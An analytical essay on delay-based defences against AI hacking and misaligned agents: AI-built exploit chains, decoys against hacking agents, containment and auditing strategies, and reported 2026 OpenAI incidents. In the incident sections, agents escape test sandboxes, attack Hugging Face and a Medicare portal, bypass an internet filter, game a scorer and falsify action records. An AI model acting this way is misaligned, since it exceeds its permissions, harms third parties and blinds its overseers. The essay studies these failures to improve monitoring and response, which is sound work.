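A laborious defence can be broken, but only with a lot of work. For example, a software company may keep its source code (the code programmers write and read) secret, so that an attacker has to work out what the program does from its machine instructions. Carlini and colleagues had the AI model Mythos Preview reconstruct plausible source code for programs of this kind, and it then found flaws in browsers and operating systems.

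One of their examples of a hard barrier shows that whether a barrier is hard or only laborious depends on the attacker. The operating system Linux places its core at a random position in memory, so an attacker with a flaw that lets them overwrite memory doesn't know what they are overwriting. A second flaw may reveal the layout. Mythos Preview built nearly a dozen working attacks on Linux by combining two to four flaws, and at least one of them got past the randomisation in this way. The randomisation is therefore a hard barrier to an attacker with only one suitable flaw, but it just adds work for one who can keep finding more.

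These attacks all started from an ordinary user's account on the machine. Mythos Preview also found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it hadn't turned any of them into a working attack. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to Linux's layers of defence.

### What the labour costs

After a developer releases a patch, people who haven't installed it are protected only by the time attackers need to write an exploit, which is a working attack on the flaw. According to Carlini and colleagues, writing one has historically taken a skilled researcher days to weeks. They gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked usable and wrote exploits for more than half of them. One exploit took half a day and cost under $1,000. A harder one took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

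Suppose a company installs patches 14 days after their release. If the time attackers need to write an exploit falls from 10 days to half a day, the company is exposed for 13.5 days instead of 4. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise organisations to install patches sooner.

The two prices are for successes chosen to show what the model could do. If half of all attempts fail, and a failure costs as much as a success, each working exploit costs twice as much. Both exploits also need a setting that is off by default. The cost of finding an unknown flaw depends on which runs are counted. The run that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. It was one of a thousand runs that together cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

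Academic researchers have since built harder tests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from two of them, which Anthropic ran on its own models. In the first, Mythos Preview attacked 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. It took full control of that part in 21 cases, despite a sandbox meant to contain such attacks. In the second, with security protections switched off, it succeeded within two hours in 157 of 898 tasks.

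Cheaper labour also changes which targets are worth attacking. As Florêncio and Herley argued, a criminal who attacks many targets has to make a profit on average. Suppose breaking into a small company earns $600 on average and takes 20 hours of skilled work at $50 an hour. The criminal would lose $400 on each company. If a model does the work for $100, he makes $500, and thousands of companies that were unprofitable to attack become targets. In the Cloud Security Alliance article *What Claude Mythos Reveals About the Future of Cybersecurity*, Borah (2026) likewise argues that companies can no longer rely on attackers deciding they aren't worth the effort.

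Borah works for a security vendor, which may profit from alarm, but he also reports that the security firm Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. If so, the labour was already getting cheaper before Mythos Preview, which fits Schneier's doubts about the model's lead. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes another sceptical argument, that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and its release caused no catastrophe. This is somewhat reassuring about the immediate danger, but GPT-5.5 had safeguards, and attackers may need time to learn how to use a new model.

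### A 32-step attack on an undefended network

AISI built a simulated company network to test whether a model can carry out a long attack by itself. The attack has 32 steps, from surveying the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 was also tested on it later.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. In 3 of 10 attempts, the newer version also completed a second simulated attack that no model had finished before.

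An attacker nobody is watching can try again after failing. If attempts are independent, five attempts give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success at the April rate and a 99 per cent chance at the May rate.

But the simulated network had no defenders or defensive software, the model started with access to it, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. In July, the UK AI Security Institute still listed the lack of defences and alert penalties as limitations. It says it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it plans to add active defences to its tests.

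If each of the 32 steps had an independent 5 per cent chance of setting off an alert, the model would finish unnoticed only 19 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent, that falls to 3 per cent. An alert prevents harm only if defenders respond soon enough, and AISI's results don't show how much time they would have, because AISI measured the model's effort in tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes, with a limit of 100 million per attempt. If a model did the 20 hours of work in 4, defenders who took 6 hours to notice and respond would be 2 hours late instead of having 14 hours to spare.

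### Decoys for AI agents

A decoy in a computer network is a fake file, password or server that honest users don't need, so anyone who touches it is probably an intruder. Decoys also affect human attackers psychologically. *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) describes the Tularosa Study, in which professional hackers spent two days attacking copies of a simulated network. Some faced decoys, some were only told that there might be deception, some had both and some had neither. Those who believed there was deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt and to become frustrated. The survey *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021) reports, apparently about the same experiment, that deception made the 130 participants slower to move and attack. Decoys can work even on attackers who know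 about them or merely believe in them, according to research cited in *Honeyquest* (2024), so even a rumour of decoys can cause delay.

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It can check a suspicious file in seconds, so caution slows it little, unlike a column of troops searching a road that may be mined. It can still waste effort on false information.

*AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) first tested fixed decoys on six models and found that they influenced, on average, fewer than a fifth of the agents' steps. The researchers then built a system that invents new decoys as an agent explores. In tests with four models and 15 web applications, these decoys absorbed 49.9 per cent of the agents' actions, and no agent broke into a real application in three tries. An agent that wastes half its actions needs about twice as many to do the same work.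 A person might give up if 20 hours of work became 40, but someone using an agent may still be willing to pay $2,000 instead of $1,000.

In *AgentTrap*, Wang, Yu and Sun (2026) had less success with a trap that also adapts to the agent. They tested eight hacking agents, each with two models, on an application with a real flaw and a separate trap, and ran each combination three times. The agents exploited the real flaw in 46 of 48 runs without the trap and in 38 with it. Two agents accounted for six of the eight prevented attacks, and several models recognised the trap. A fixed decoy barely reduced the number of successes, to 44, but made the agents use more time and tokens.

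A decoy may also get credit for the effect of a repair. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) separated the two effects in 60 sessions in which a small model had to steal records from a mock service. At first, one page of the service leaked a real access key.

| Defence | Records stolen | Intruder cut off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 of 20 sessions | 0 of 20 |
| Leaking page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
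| Real key replaced with a fake one that triggers an alarm | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

All of the prevention came from closing the leak, which was a hard barrier. The fake key revealed the intruder, which would be valuable if there were another flaw to find. In an earlier trial, a slightly larger model ignored decoys placed beside a real leak and stole the records in six requests. In another trial, an honest AI agent fell for a decoy and lost its access, although it already had a valid key.

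In a further test, Ghifiardi connected a decoy login directly to access control. The service refused the intruder's valid key about 0.3 seconds after the decoy login began, while an honest user completed all 100 requests. Automation can therefore shorten the defender's response time as well as the attack. Ghifiardi used only small models and one mock service, so real systems may give different results.

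*A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that uses decoys and attack patterns to identify intruders, then sends all their later requests to an isolated copy of the application. An AI model planned the decoys for each application in 7 to 16 minutes for about $2. The researchers tested the defence against Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, a hacking framework that criminals and spies had used in real attacks. Each attacked every application once per setting.

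| Attacker and test | Real application compromised without decoys | With decoys and redirection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, original 40 tasks | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX, original 40 tasks | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX, 20 new tasks | 15 | 0 |

With decoys, ARTEX completed runs on only 38 of the 40 original tasks, because two applications failed to start properly. Seven of the 38 runs were invalid because ARTEX had used a web tool, but none of the 38 compromised the real application. On the original tasks, the system typically identified ARTEX after six requests and 27 seconds. ARTEX still found a working attack in 26 of the 60 tasks with decoys, but redirecting ARTEX to the copy protected the real application. Roh and colleagues didn't compare redirection with blocking the same intruders, which might have worked as well. Their system also never had to recognise an intruder who returned under another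 identity.

Attackers can prepare their agents for decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that a hacking agent identified open-source decoy servers in 97 per cent of cases when its instructions listed clues to look for, and in 19 per cent when they did not. A warning about decoys may make a person hesitate, but it can make an agent better at avoiding them, and attackers can copy the instructions for free. An agent that skips every suspicious server might also skip real ones, so a defender could try making real servers look like decoys.

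### Delays that automation does not shorten

Some delays come from a wait that the defender controls. If an attack takes *W* hours of labour and *F* hours of fixed waiting, and a model does the labour *s* times faster, the total is

*W* / *s* + *F*.

If an attack takes 20 hours of labour and involves no waiting, a model that works ten times faster cuts it to 2 hours. If the attacker also has to wait 48 hours, the total falls only from 68 hours to 50, and the attack would still take 48 hours with an infinitely fast model.

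A rate limit, which caps how often someone may try something, creates such a wait. A fast computer can try every four-letter password in under half a second, but if the website accepts only ten guesses an hour, trying them all takes more than five years. A model may still help the attacker by guessing likely passwords first. The limit also has to cover attempts spread over many accounts, and it doesn't help if a flaw lets the attacker skip the login. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview found several such flaws.

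Roh and colleagues delayed each deceptive answer by two to four seconds. A thousand requests made one after another would take 33 to 67 minutes. An agent sending a hundred at a time would finish in 20 to 40 seconds, so the defender also has to limit simultaneous requests.

Human approval makes an attacker wait until the approver is at work. If a second employee has to approve every large payment the next morning, AI can't shorten that wait. But it can write a convincing request, or so many that the employee has little time to check each one. In an eight-hour day, an employee can spend 24 minutes on each of 20 requests, but only one minute on each of 480.

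Approvals also delay defenders, as the human review of Mythos Preview's findings did. A company may therefore want to keep a compulsory wait for large payments but exempt urgent patches.

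## Quickly built containment for AI systems that misbehave

A developer's own AI agent can leave its test environment or break into someone else's computer while working on an ordinary task, although nobody asked it to. Containment that delays the agent by a few hours or days gives the developer's staff time to stop it, provided they notice what it is doing.

### Many chances to catch a misaligned model

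Anthropic's 2025 essay *Putting up Bumpers* proposes catching and correcting misaligned models, meaning those whose aims differ from their developer's, without first working out a full theory of alignment. The title refers to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters.

The developer trains a model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Several times during training, auditors examine the model with many methods at once, such as studying its internal activity and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, the developer looks for the likely cause, returns to an earlier version of the model and trains it again. Once the audits find nothing, the developer releases the model but keeps monitoring it, and repeats the process if a new warning sign appears.

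Anthropic doesn't consider any of the methods reliable by itself, but it expects about half a dozen largely independent ones to be enough for models roughly as capable as human experts. It worries most that repeated retraining may eventually produce a model that passes the audits but is still misaligned.

A simple calculation shows how serious this could be. Let *m* be the chance that a round of training produces a dangerously misaligned model, and *e* the chance that such a model passes every audit. If aligned models always pass and the rounds are independent, the chance that the first model to pass is misaligned is

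*me* / (*me* + 1 − *m*).

The table assumes that each method misses 30 per cent of misaligned models.

| Audit methods | Chance of misalignment if *m* is 50% | Chance of misalignment if *m* is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Two independent methods | 8% | 45% |
| Six independent methods | 0.07% | 0.7% |
| Six methods, with a shared weakness that lets 5% of misaligned models pass them all | 5% | 31% |

A long series of failed audits is a bad sign because it suggests *m* is high. Anthropic thinks a developer with excellent versions of all the methods might be able to repeat the process thousands of times, while one with only two or three methods might be misled after a few rounds. It also expects the strategy to start failing once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety.

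Anthropic suggests testing the audits by having researchers who know all of them deliberately build a misaligned model meant to pass. If the model passes, the audits need work, but if it fails, that is only weak evidence of safety, because the researchers can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

### The bare minimum

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) sets out four measures concerning AI agents that do much of the work of developing AI. The measures came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants.

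Two of the measures should be in place by the time agents automate most of a developer's research and engineering. A developer has reached that point when giving up the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. People at the company should thoroughly understand how it trains and tests its models. They should also be able to detect agents that misuse large amounts of computing power, and have a plan for restricting them or shutting them down.

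The other two measures apply once agents could quickly improve AI systems to a catastrophic level, for example within a year, with little human help. Developers should then promptly tell their home governments about new dangers and protect their software from theft by outsiders, employees or the agents themselves.

Even a bare minimum can be expensive or slow to put in place. Clymer and Duan's group write that most safety practices need more than two years of preparation, and that protecting software from the most capable attackers would take years of concerted effort. The shutdown plan is closer to a hasty obstacle, since a company can write one in days. But the plan only helps if someone detects the misbehaviour and has the authority to act on it.

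### The demand for high assurance

The opposing view is that a developer should have a convincing argument that a powerful system is safe before relying on it. Anthropic concedes that its strategy largely gives up on such arguments. Trial and error works only if the developer survives each error and learns from it, and a sufficiently capable misaligned system might cause irreversible harm. OscarD prefers one strong safety argument to many weak layers for a similar reason.

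Anthropic replies that developers are unlikely to have such an argument in time, because competition is strong and regulation is weak. It also claims that better audits are the easier way to reach whatever confidence is achievable in the near future.

Another argument for quickly built containment is that companies may adopt only measures that are inexpensive and quick to implement. Many high-assurance plans depend on enough political will to impose serious costs and delays. Without it, research on those plans will protect nobody. Public discussion may hide this problem, because employees would make their company look reckless if they described how little delay it would accept, and outsiders may avoid recommending inexpensive measures for fear of lowering expectations.

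This is a good reason to develop cheap measures, but it doesn't make them adequate, because a company's unwillingness to pay for strong containment doesn't change how strong the containment needs to be. Three incidents at OpenAI in 2026 provide some evidence about whether cheap measures reduce harm in practice.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the agents had no direct internet access and got software packages from an internal server. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. Many agents looked for ways to cheat instead of giving up.

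OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. Their report for the research organisation METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had turned the package server into a message board. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

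OpenAI had several warnings before the attack. The dates and times below are in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Date | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents got onto the internet through the package server, and around the same time a team noticed forbidden internet use | Did not end the access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported suspicious scanning, and staff traced it to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test wasn't required |
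| 5–6 July | Staff found that someone had taken full control of the package server | Rebuilt the server and blocked the known routes |
| 8 July | Agents got onto the internet through the rebuilt server | Nothing |
| 11 July | Agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's systems | Nothing |
| 19 July, 12.03 | A monitoring tool raised an alarm about the package server | Began stopping the runs at 17.37 |
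| 20 July | Staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files | Contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

The new blocks on the hastily rebuilt server delayed the agents by about a day at most. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were online six minutes after midnight on 8 July. They then needed 76 hours to get confidential data from Hugging Face. OpenAI could have used those three days to stop them, but its staff didn't know that the agents were online.

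OpenAI says its incident response leaders didn't know about the message board when they rebuilt the server, although responders had already found it on 27 June. The information didn't reach the people who decided to resume testing. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also points to missed warnings and gaps in monitoring.

OpenAI staff didn't end the attack either. Wijk and colleagues write that it wound down after many agents' runs ended on 12 July, and they don't know why so many ended then. When OpenAI later asked Hugging Face to replace the stolen passwords and keys, it learned that Hugging Face had already replaced some of them. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI discovered its own part in the break-in.

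The response on 19 July was also slow compared with the agents. In the five and a half hours before staff began stopping the runs, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took full control of a machine running the package server.

### Why many agents shorten a delay

Containment that would hold one agent for weeks may hold a large group for less than an hour. Suppose an agent has a constant chance each hour of finding a way out and needs 1,000 hours on average. If 1,200 agents search independently, the first will get out after an average of 50 minutes (1,000 / 1,200 hours).

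If the agents can't share the method, only about 28 of the 1,200 will have escaped after a day, but if they can, all of them may escape soon after the first. Keeping agents apart therefore limits the size of an escape but doesn't delay the first one. Publishing a jailbreak similarly spreads a working method among people who want to misuse a model.

OpenAI had trained the model behind most of the attack to keep working for a long time, and it reports that its models rarely gave up on a task. The longer the agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board. Tedious work won't make such an agent give up, but the developer can limit how long each agent runs.

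### The Medicare files

On 18 June (early on 19 June in Australia), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models was researching medical spending. It first tried to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. When that failed, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from government documents that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

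The institute's protections held, but they didn't give Medicare any useful time, because there is no sign that anyone took the first attempt as a warning. The break-in seems to have taken an hour or less. The agent read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records.

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the break-in, so anyone else who discovered the flaw could have used it too. Australian dates show how that time passed:

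| Period | Days | What was holding up the response |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | OpenAI had not yet recorded the incident, which it found in a review of billions of past runs |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI had recorded the incident but had not told the Australian government |
| 10 to 15 September | 5 | The agency that runs the portal had to notice the message, confirm the flaw and take the portal offline |

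OpenAI sent its warning to an email address for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why government systems had failed to detect the break-in.

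The bare minimum measures might not have led to an earlier warning. Clymer and Duan's group asks developers to report potentially catastrophic risks to their home governments. This break-in was far from catastrophic, and Australia isn't OpenAI's home government. A developer whose agents can reach computers around the world also needs a way to warn the owners of those computers.

Another incident was also discovered late. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI stoppt erneut* that an independent researcher reconstructed in September how OpenAI agents had overused a United Nations statistics service in the spring.

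### The training run of 20 September

OpenAI changed its procedures after the attack on Hugging Face. Its August report describes software that checks agents' written reasoning and actions for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes, and the most serious alerts go to someone on call day and night. If the responders can't tell within another 30 minutes whether the alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity.

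OpenAI says this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. If the staff had met both targets, they would have had about 23 hours to spare. The claim is plausible, because many agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI already knew what to look for by then, and Wijk and colleagues did not check its report. The alert of 27 June also shows that staff can investigate a warning and still decide not to stop the test.

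The next test of OpenAI's procedures came on 20 September. An agent in a training run had to identify the author of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed and a filter blocked its direct requests, it found a gap in another part of the filtering and used it to question an outside chatbot.

Monitoring flagged the agent's bypass of its internet restrictions within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff were unsure whether to stop it themselves. They did so about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The agent questioned a chatbot, but it could have done much more in that time.

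OpenAI's safety case for this training run assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The model did reach the internet, which shows that a formal safety argument can rest on a barrier that fails. Monitoring detected the access and, though imperfect, limited the consequences.

OpenAI abandoned training that model and paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and tested its systems further. This is evidence that companies will sometimes accept measures that disrupt their work, although OpenAI did so only after several incidents.

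### Whether anyone could use the time

| Incident | Delay from barriers | Time until detection | Time from detection to response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Up to a day at the rebuilt server, then three days before agents obtained confidential data | 11.5 days after agents got back online | 5.5 hours until staff began stopping the runs |
| Medicare | Apparently an hour or less | Up to 54 days | 29 days until OpenAI sent a warning, and 5 more until the portal was offline |
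| 20 September | Unknown | 15 minutes | About 2.5 hours until staff stopped the run |

The barriers in the Hugging Face case caused the longest delay, but nobody was ready to use it. If OpenAI had detected and stopped those agents in less than three hours, as it did on 20 September, it would have prevented the break-in with about three days to spare. The same response would have been too late to keep the agent out of the Medicare portal, but OpenAI could have warned the Australian government that day instead of twelve weeks later.

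Better barriers would also have helped, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents improve. One way to shorten the response is to decide in advance when to stop. As when searching a road that may be mined, staff should pause if the chance that the alert is real, multiplied by the harm of carrying on, exceeds the cost of pausing. If a pause costs $50,000 and an uninterrupted break-in would cost $5 million, they should pause whenever the chance is above 1 per cent. Most pauses would then be for false alarms. On-call staff who have to justify each pause will probably stop too few runs, so it makes sense for OpenAI to require a pause unless staff can rule out a real incident.

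### How many more warnings there will be

Anthropic's strategy depends on warning signs appearing before any irreversible harm, and many have appeared so far. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results. OpenAI later reviewed the training of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and found that attempts to probe and exploit the training environment had become more frequent as training went on. This supports Anthropic's view that known methods can detect misalignment, but only if someone applies them in time.

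The attack also exposed a gap in the strategy, because audits that decide whether a model is fit for release can't protect anyone from what it does during testing. The model that did most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and the damage happened during a test. Containment has to hold during tests too, at least long enough for staff to end them.

Later warnings may be harder to see. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot and says it might be the last. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7 per cent of the records they evaluated contained small successful falsifications. OpenAI says no attempt it observed changed the logs used by its monitors, so the two reports may be describing different records. The agents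 were trying to deceive an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. But a system that hid its actions from reviewers could prevent the early detection that this kind of containment depends on.

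## When delay makes the harm worse

The OpenAI agent that got around its internet filter on 20 September 2026 only questioned a chatbot. If the filter had held for another year, the first agent to get past it might have been able to do much more. While AI systems are growing more powerful, delaying harm may therefore make it worse.

### The doomed climber

In *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) use this worry to argue against AI safety measures. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. Without it, she will soon fall and break a few bones. Giving it to her would be wrong, because she would climb higher and still fall, perhaps to her death.

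The AI version has four premises:

1. A serious safety failure will certainly happen. Cappelen and colleagues suggest counting any event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't take it.

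It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The second and third premises concern averages, so the climber may land on pillows or on spikes, as long as higher falls are worse on average. Cappelen and colleagues don't extend the argument to locking a front door, because a locked door doesn't make burglars more dangerous. They offer the argument as a puzzle, and anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

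Cappelen and colleagues consider three replies. In one, optimists reject the first premise because they expect safety to improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. Near-perfect safety also requires ever finer control, which isn't needed to cause damage. Even if AI strengthened safety and danger equally, a short period in which danger outpaced safety could be enough for a disaster.

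These points make an eventual failure likely, but it could take a long time to happen. If the chance of failure is 1 per cent each year, failure is certain in the long run, but there is still a 37 per cent chance of a century without one.

Mitigation means limiting the damage when a failure comes, like hanging a net under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues think it faces the same obstacles as prevention, and that undoing damage is harder than causing it. They add that mitigation may spread out the possible dates of failure, which is bad if damage grows steeply with time. Suppose the harm is the square of the number of years before failure. A failure in year 4 does 16 units of harm. If failure is equally likely in year 2 or year 6, the average date is the same, but the average harm is (4 + 36) / 2, or 20. A measure that also halved the damage at every date would reduce this to 10. Cappelen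 and colleagues accept that some measures do limit the damage. Handles on the cliff would help the climber up and let her slow her fall, so they could be a good idea even if she fell from higher.

Holists, in the paper's terms, count all the harm and benefit over time instead of only the first failure. Some of them expect people to learn from a serious failure. Others think the benefits of AI outweigh even a catastrophe, or that if a catastrophe is unavoidable, smaller disasters before it are still worth preventing. The paper illustrates this last view with a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. If you can save only the village, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but 2,000 fewer people will die in total.

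Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every later climb worse too, and that organisations learn slowly. They consider the benefits of very powerful AI too speculative to rely on. They agree that saving the village is right, but doubt that anyone can be so sure of what AI will do. Safety measures might also attract investment and bring the catastrophe forward. They concede that this case is complicated.

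### Which premise carries the weight

The argument depends most on the second premise, which combines two claims. One, that a more powerful system does more damage when it fails, is plausible. The other is that the size of the first failure is a good guide to the total harm. The village example contradicts this, since the first attack is larger but the world is still better off. Cappelen and colleagues describe holism as a challenge to the third premise, but holists can accept the third premise and reject the second.

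Developers may carry on after an AI failure, unlike a climber, whose climb ends with a fall. The table shows why this matters. It covers ten years, again on the assumption that the harm of a failure is the square of the year in which it happens. Failures happen every two years without safeguards and every five years with them.

| | Harm of the first failure | Total harm |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, development continues | 4 | 220 |
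| Safeguards, development continues | 25 | 125 |
| No safeguards, development ends after the first failure | 4 | 4 |
| Safeguards, development ends after the first failure | 25 | 25 |

If development continues, safeguards make the first failure six times as large but reduce the total harm by 43 per cent, because failures are fewer. Cappelen and colleagues overlook this when they extend their reasoning from one climb to many. In this example, safeguards do harm only if an early failure would have ended development or led to much better protection. It is hard to argue both that people learn little from failures and that an early failure would save them from a later one.

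*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that dangerous industries stay safe by preserving ways to report mistakes, learn from them and recover. If so, organisations will differ in what they learn from a small failure. OpenAI's record is mixed. It quickly resumed testing after the July server break-in, but paused most work on its best models in September. None of its incidents came close to causing 10,000 deaths, the kind of failure the argument is about, so we can't tell from them how developers would react to one.

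The third premise also doesn't hold for every safety measure. A filter that lets a company release a stronger model resembles the climber's chalk. But repairing a hospital's software doesn't make the next model more powerful, and halting development keeps models at their current level. A commenter on LessWrong, who had only skimmed the paper, objected that a halt is the main measure some safety advocates want. The argument is compatible with a halt, and Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on certain research as a possible consequence. It is best read as a warning about measures that delay a failure while letting the system grow more powerful.

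Levees, the embankments that keep rivers off low-lying land, can make some floods worse and still reduce harm overall. UC Davis reports on a study of one levee district on the Mississippi. When levees there overflow or break, the long-term damage can be far worse than it would have been without them. Yet the study estimated that they prevented $51 million of flood damage a year. The comparison doesn't apply to an AI failure so large that nobody can recover from it, because no number of small disasters avoided would make up for it.

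### False security

Losses are larger partly because people build behind levees. *A Flood of Construction* (Georgic and Klaiber, 2022) compared American areas that had new levees with areas that had none, and found that the levees raised the rate of house building by more than 50 per cent. The effect faded over the following decades. Official maps can also encourage building. *How the ‘Safe Development Paradox’ Shapes Risky Floodplain Growth*, from the floodplain managers' association ASFPM, describes research in more than 2,300 counties that found building concentrated just outside the zones marked as high-risk.

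More building doesn't necessarily mean more risk. If a barrier reduces the chance of a disaster to a fraction *q* of what it was, and people's reliance on it multiplies the damage by *k*, the expected harm changes by a factor of

*q* × *k*.

A levee that prevents nine floods in ten still reduces expected damage by 85 per cent if the property behind it grows by half (0.1 × 1.5 = 0.15). With the same growth, a weak barrier that prevents one disaster in five would increase expected damage by 20 per cent (0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2). Defences that delay harm are often weak, so overconfidence in them is more dangerous than overconfidence in strong defences.

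A cheap defence may also displace a better one. Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein tested this in *Nudging out support for a carbon tax*. In one experiment, 70 per cent of people asked only about a carbon tax said they would introduce it. Other participants could also choose a nudge, a small change in how a choice is presented, to encourage the use of green energy. Far fewer of them chose the tax, either alone or with the nudge.

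*The Hidden Cost of Nudging*, the researchers' own account, reports the effect in six studies. A nudge to save for retirement also reduced support for expanding social security. Graduates of a public policy school responded the same way, and even those with policymaking experience thought the nudges were more effective than the economic policies.

A cheap measure can do more harm than good even if it only slightly reduces support for a stronger one. Suppose the cheap measure prevents 5 per cent of some harm, the strong one prevents 60 per cent, and their effects add up. The cheap measure then makes things worse if it lowers the chance of getting the strong one by more than about 8 percentage points (5 / 60).

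These experiments measured what people said they would support, and none concerned AI. AI companies may also turn down strong measures whether or not an easier one exists. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the term "safety tax" for what a developer gives up by making a system safer, and points out that developers have more reason to avoid a higher tax. If a company would otherwise have done nothing, an easy measure doesn't displace a stronger one. The closest AI example of such displacement is OpenAI's rebuilt package server. Without that quick repair, OpenAI might have kept its hacking tests stopped for longer.

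The experiments also suggest a remedy. Carnegie Mellon University, where two of the researchers worked, reports that the nudge no longer reduced support for the tax once participants knew how small the nudge's effect was, and that they were still just as willing to support the nudge. An AI developer could publish how long it expects a safeguard to delay an expert, not just announce that the safeguard exists.

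### The cost of clearing up

A barrier can also obstruct or endanger the side that built it. Withholding an AI model can delay other defenders, and a minefield may stay dangerous long after the enemy has gone.

The best evidence on how records affect this danger comes from the Netherlands in 1945. About 3,300 surrendered German soldiers, organised as the Draeger Brigade, cleared nearly 1.1 million mines there between May and December. Two Canadian engineer officers began studying the work, and a British military research unit turned their study into a full report. *Lessons from the Past*, an article by the mine-clearance adviser Evans, summarises the findings. The brigade had 290 accidents, which caused 563 casualties, including 165 deaths.

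The clearance teams worked from excellent German records. At one minefield in The Hague, a single platoon took two days to clear 900 mines that an engineer battalion had taken five days to lay. Near Derna, by contrast, clearing had taken far more labour than laying, so a good map can remove most of the work that makes mines effective at causing delay.

Two battalions of the brigade had very different accident rates:

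| | 20th Pioneer Battalion | 346th Pioneer Battalion |
|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Well-marked and recorded coastal minefields | For much of the time, unrecorded or scattered minefields near Arnhem |
| Mines lifted per accident | 5,500 | 1,240 |
| Mines lifted per casualty | 2,720 | 580 |

The 346th had nearly five times as many casualties for each mine it lifted. Poor records were probably one reason, but many of the mines it had to clear were also Schuminen, small wooden anti-personnel mines that detectors rarely found. Working methods also differed between battalions. The battalion with the lowest casualty rate never put more than four men in a clearing party, while another sometimes had twenty men working along the same row of mines.

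In Britain the army had laid the mines itself. It expected a German invasion in the summer of 1940 and had lost much of its equipment in France. Evans (2017), in *World War II Coastal Minefields in the United Kingdom*, counts 1,997 minefields with about 340,000 to 350,000 mines. The Germans never landed, so the mines did not delay an invading army.

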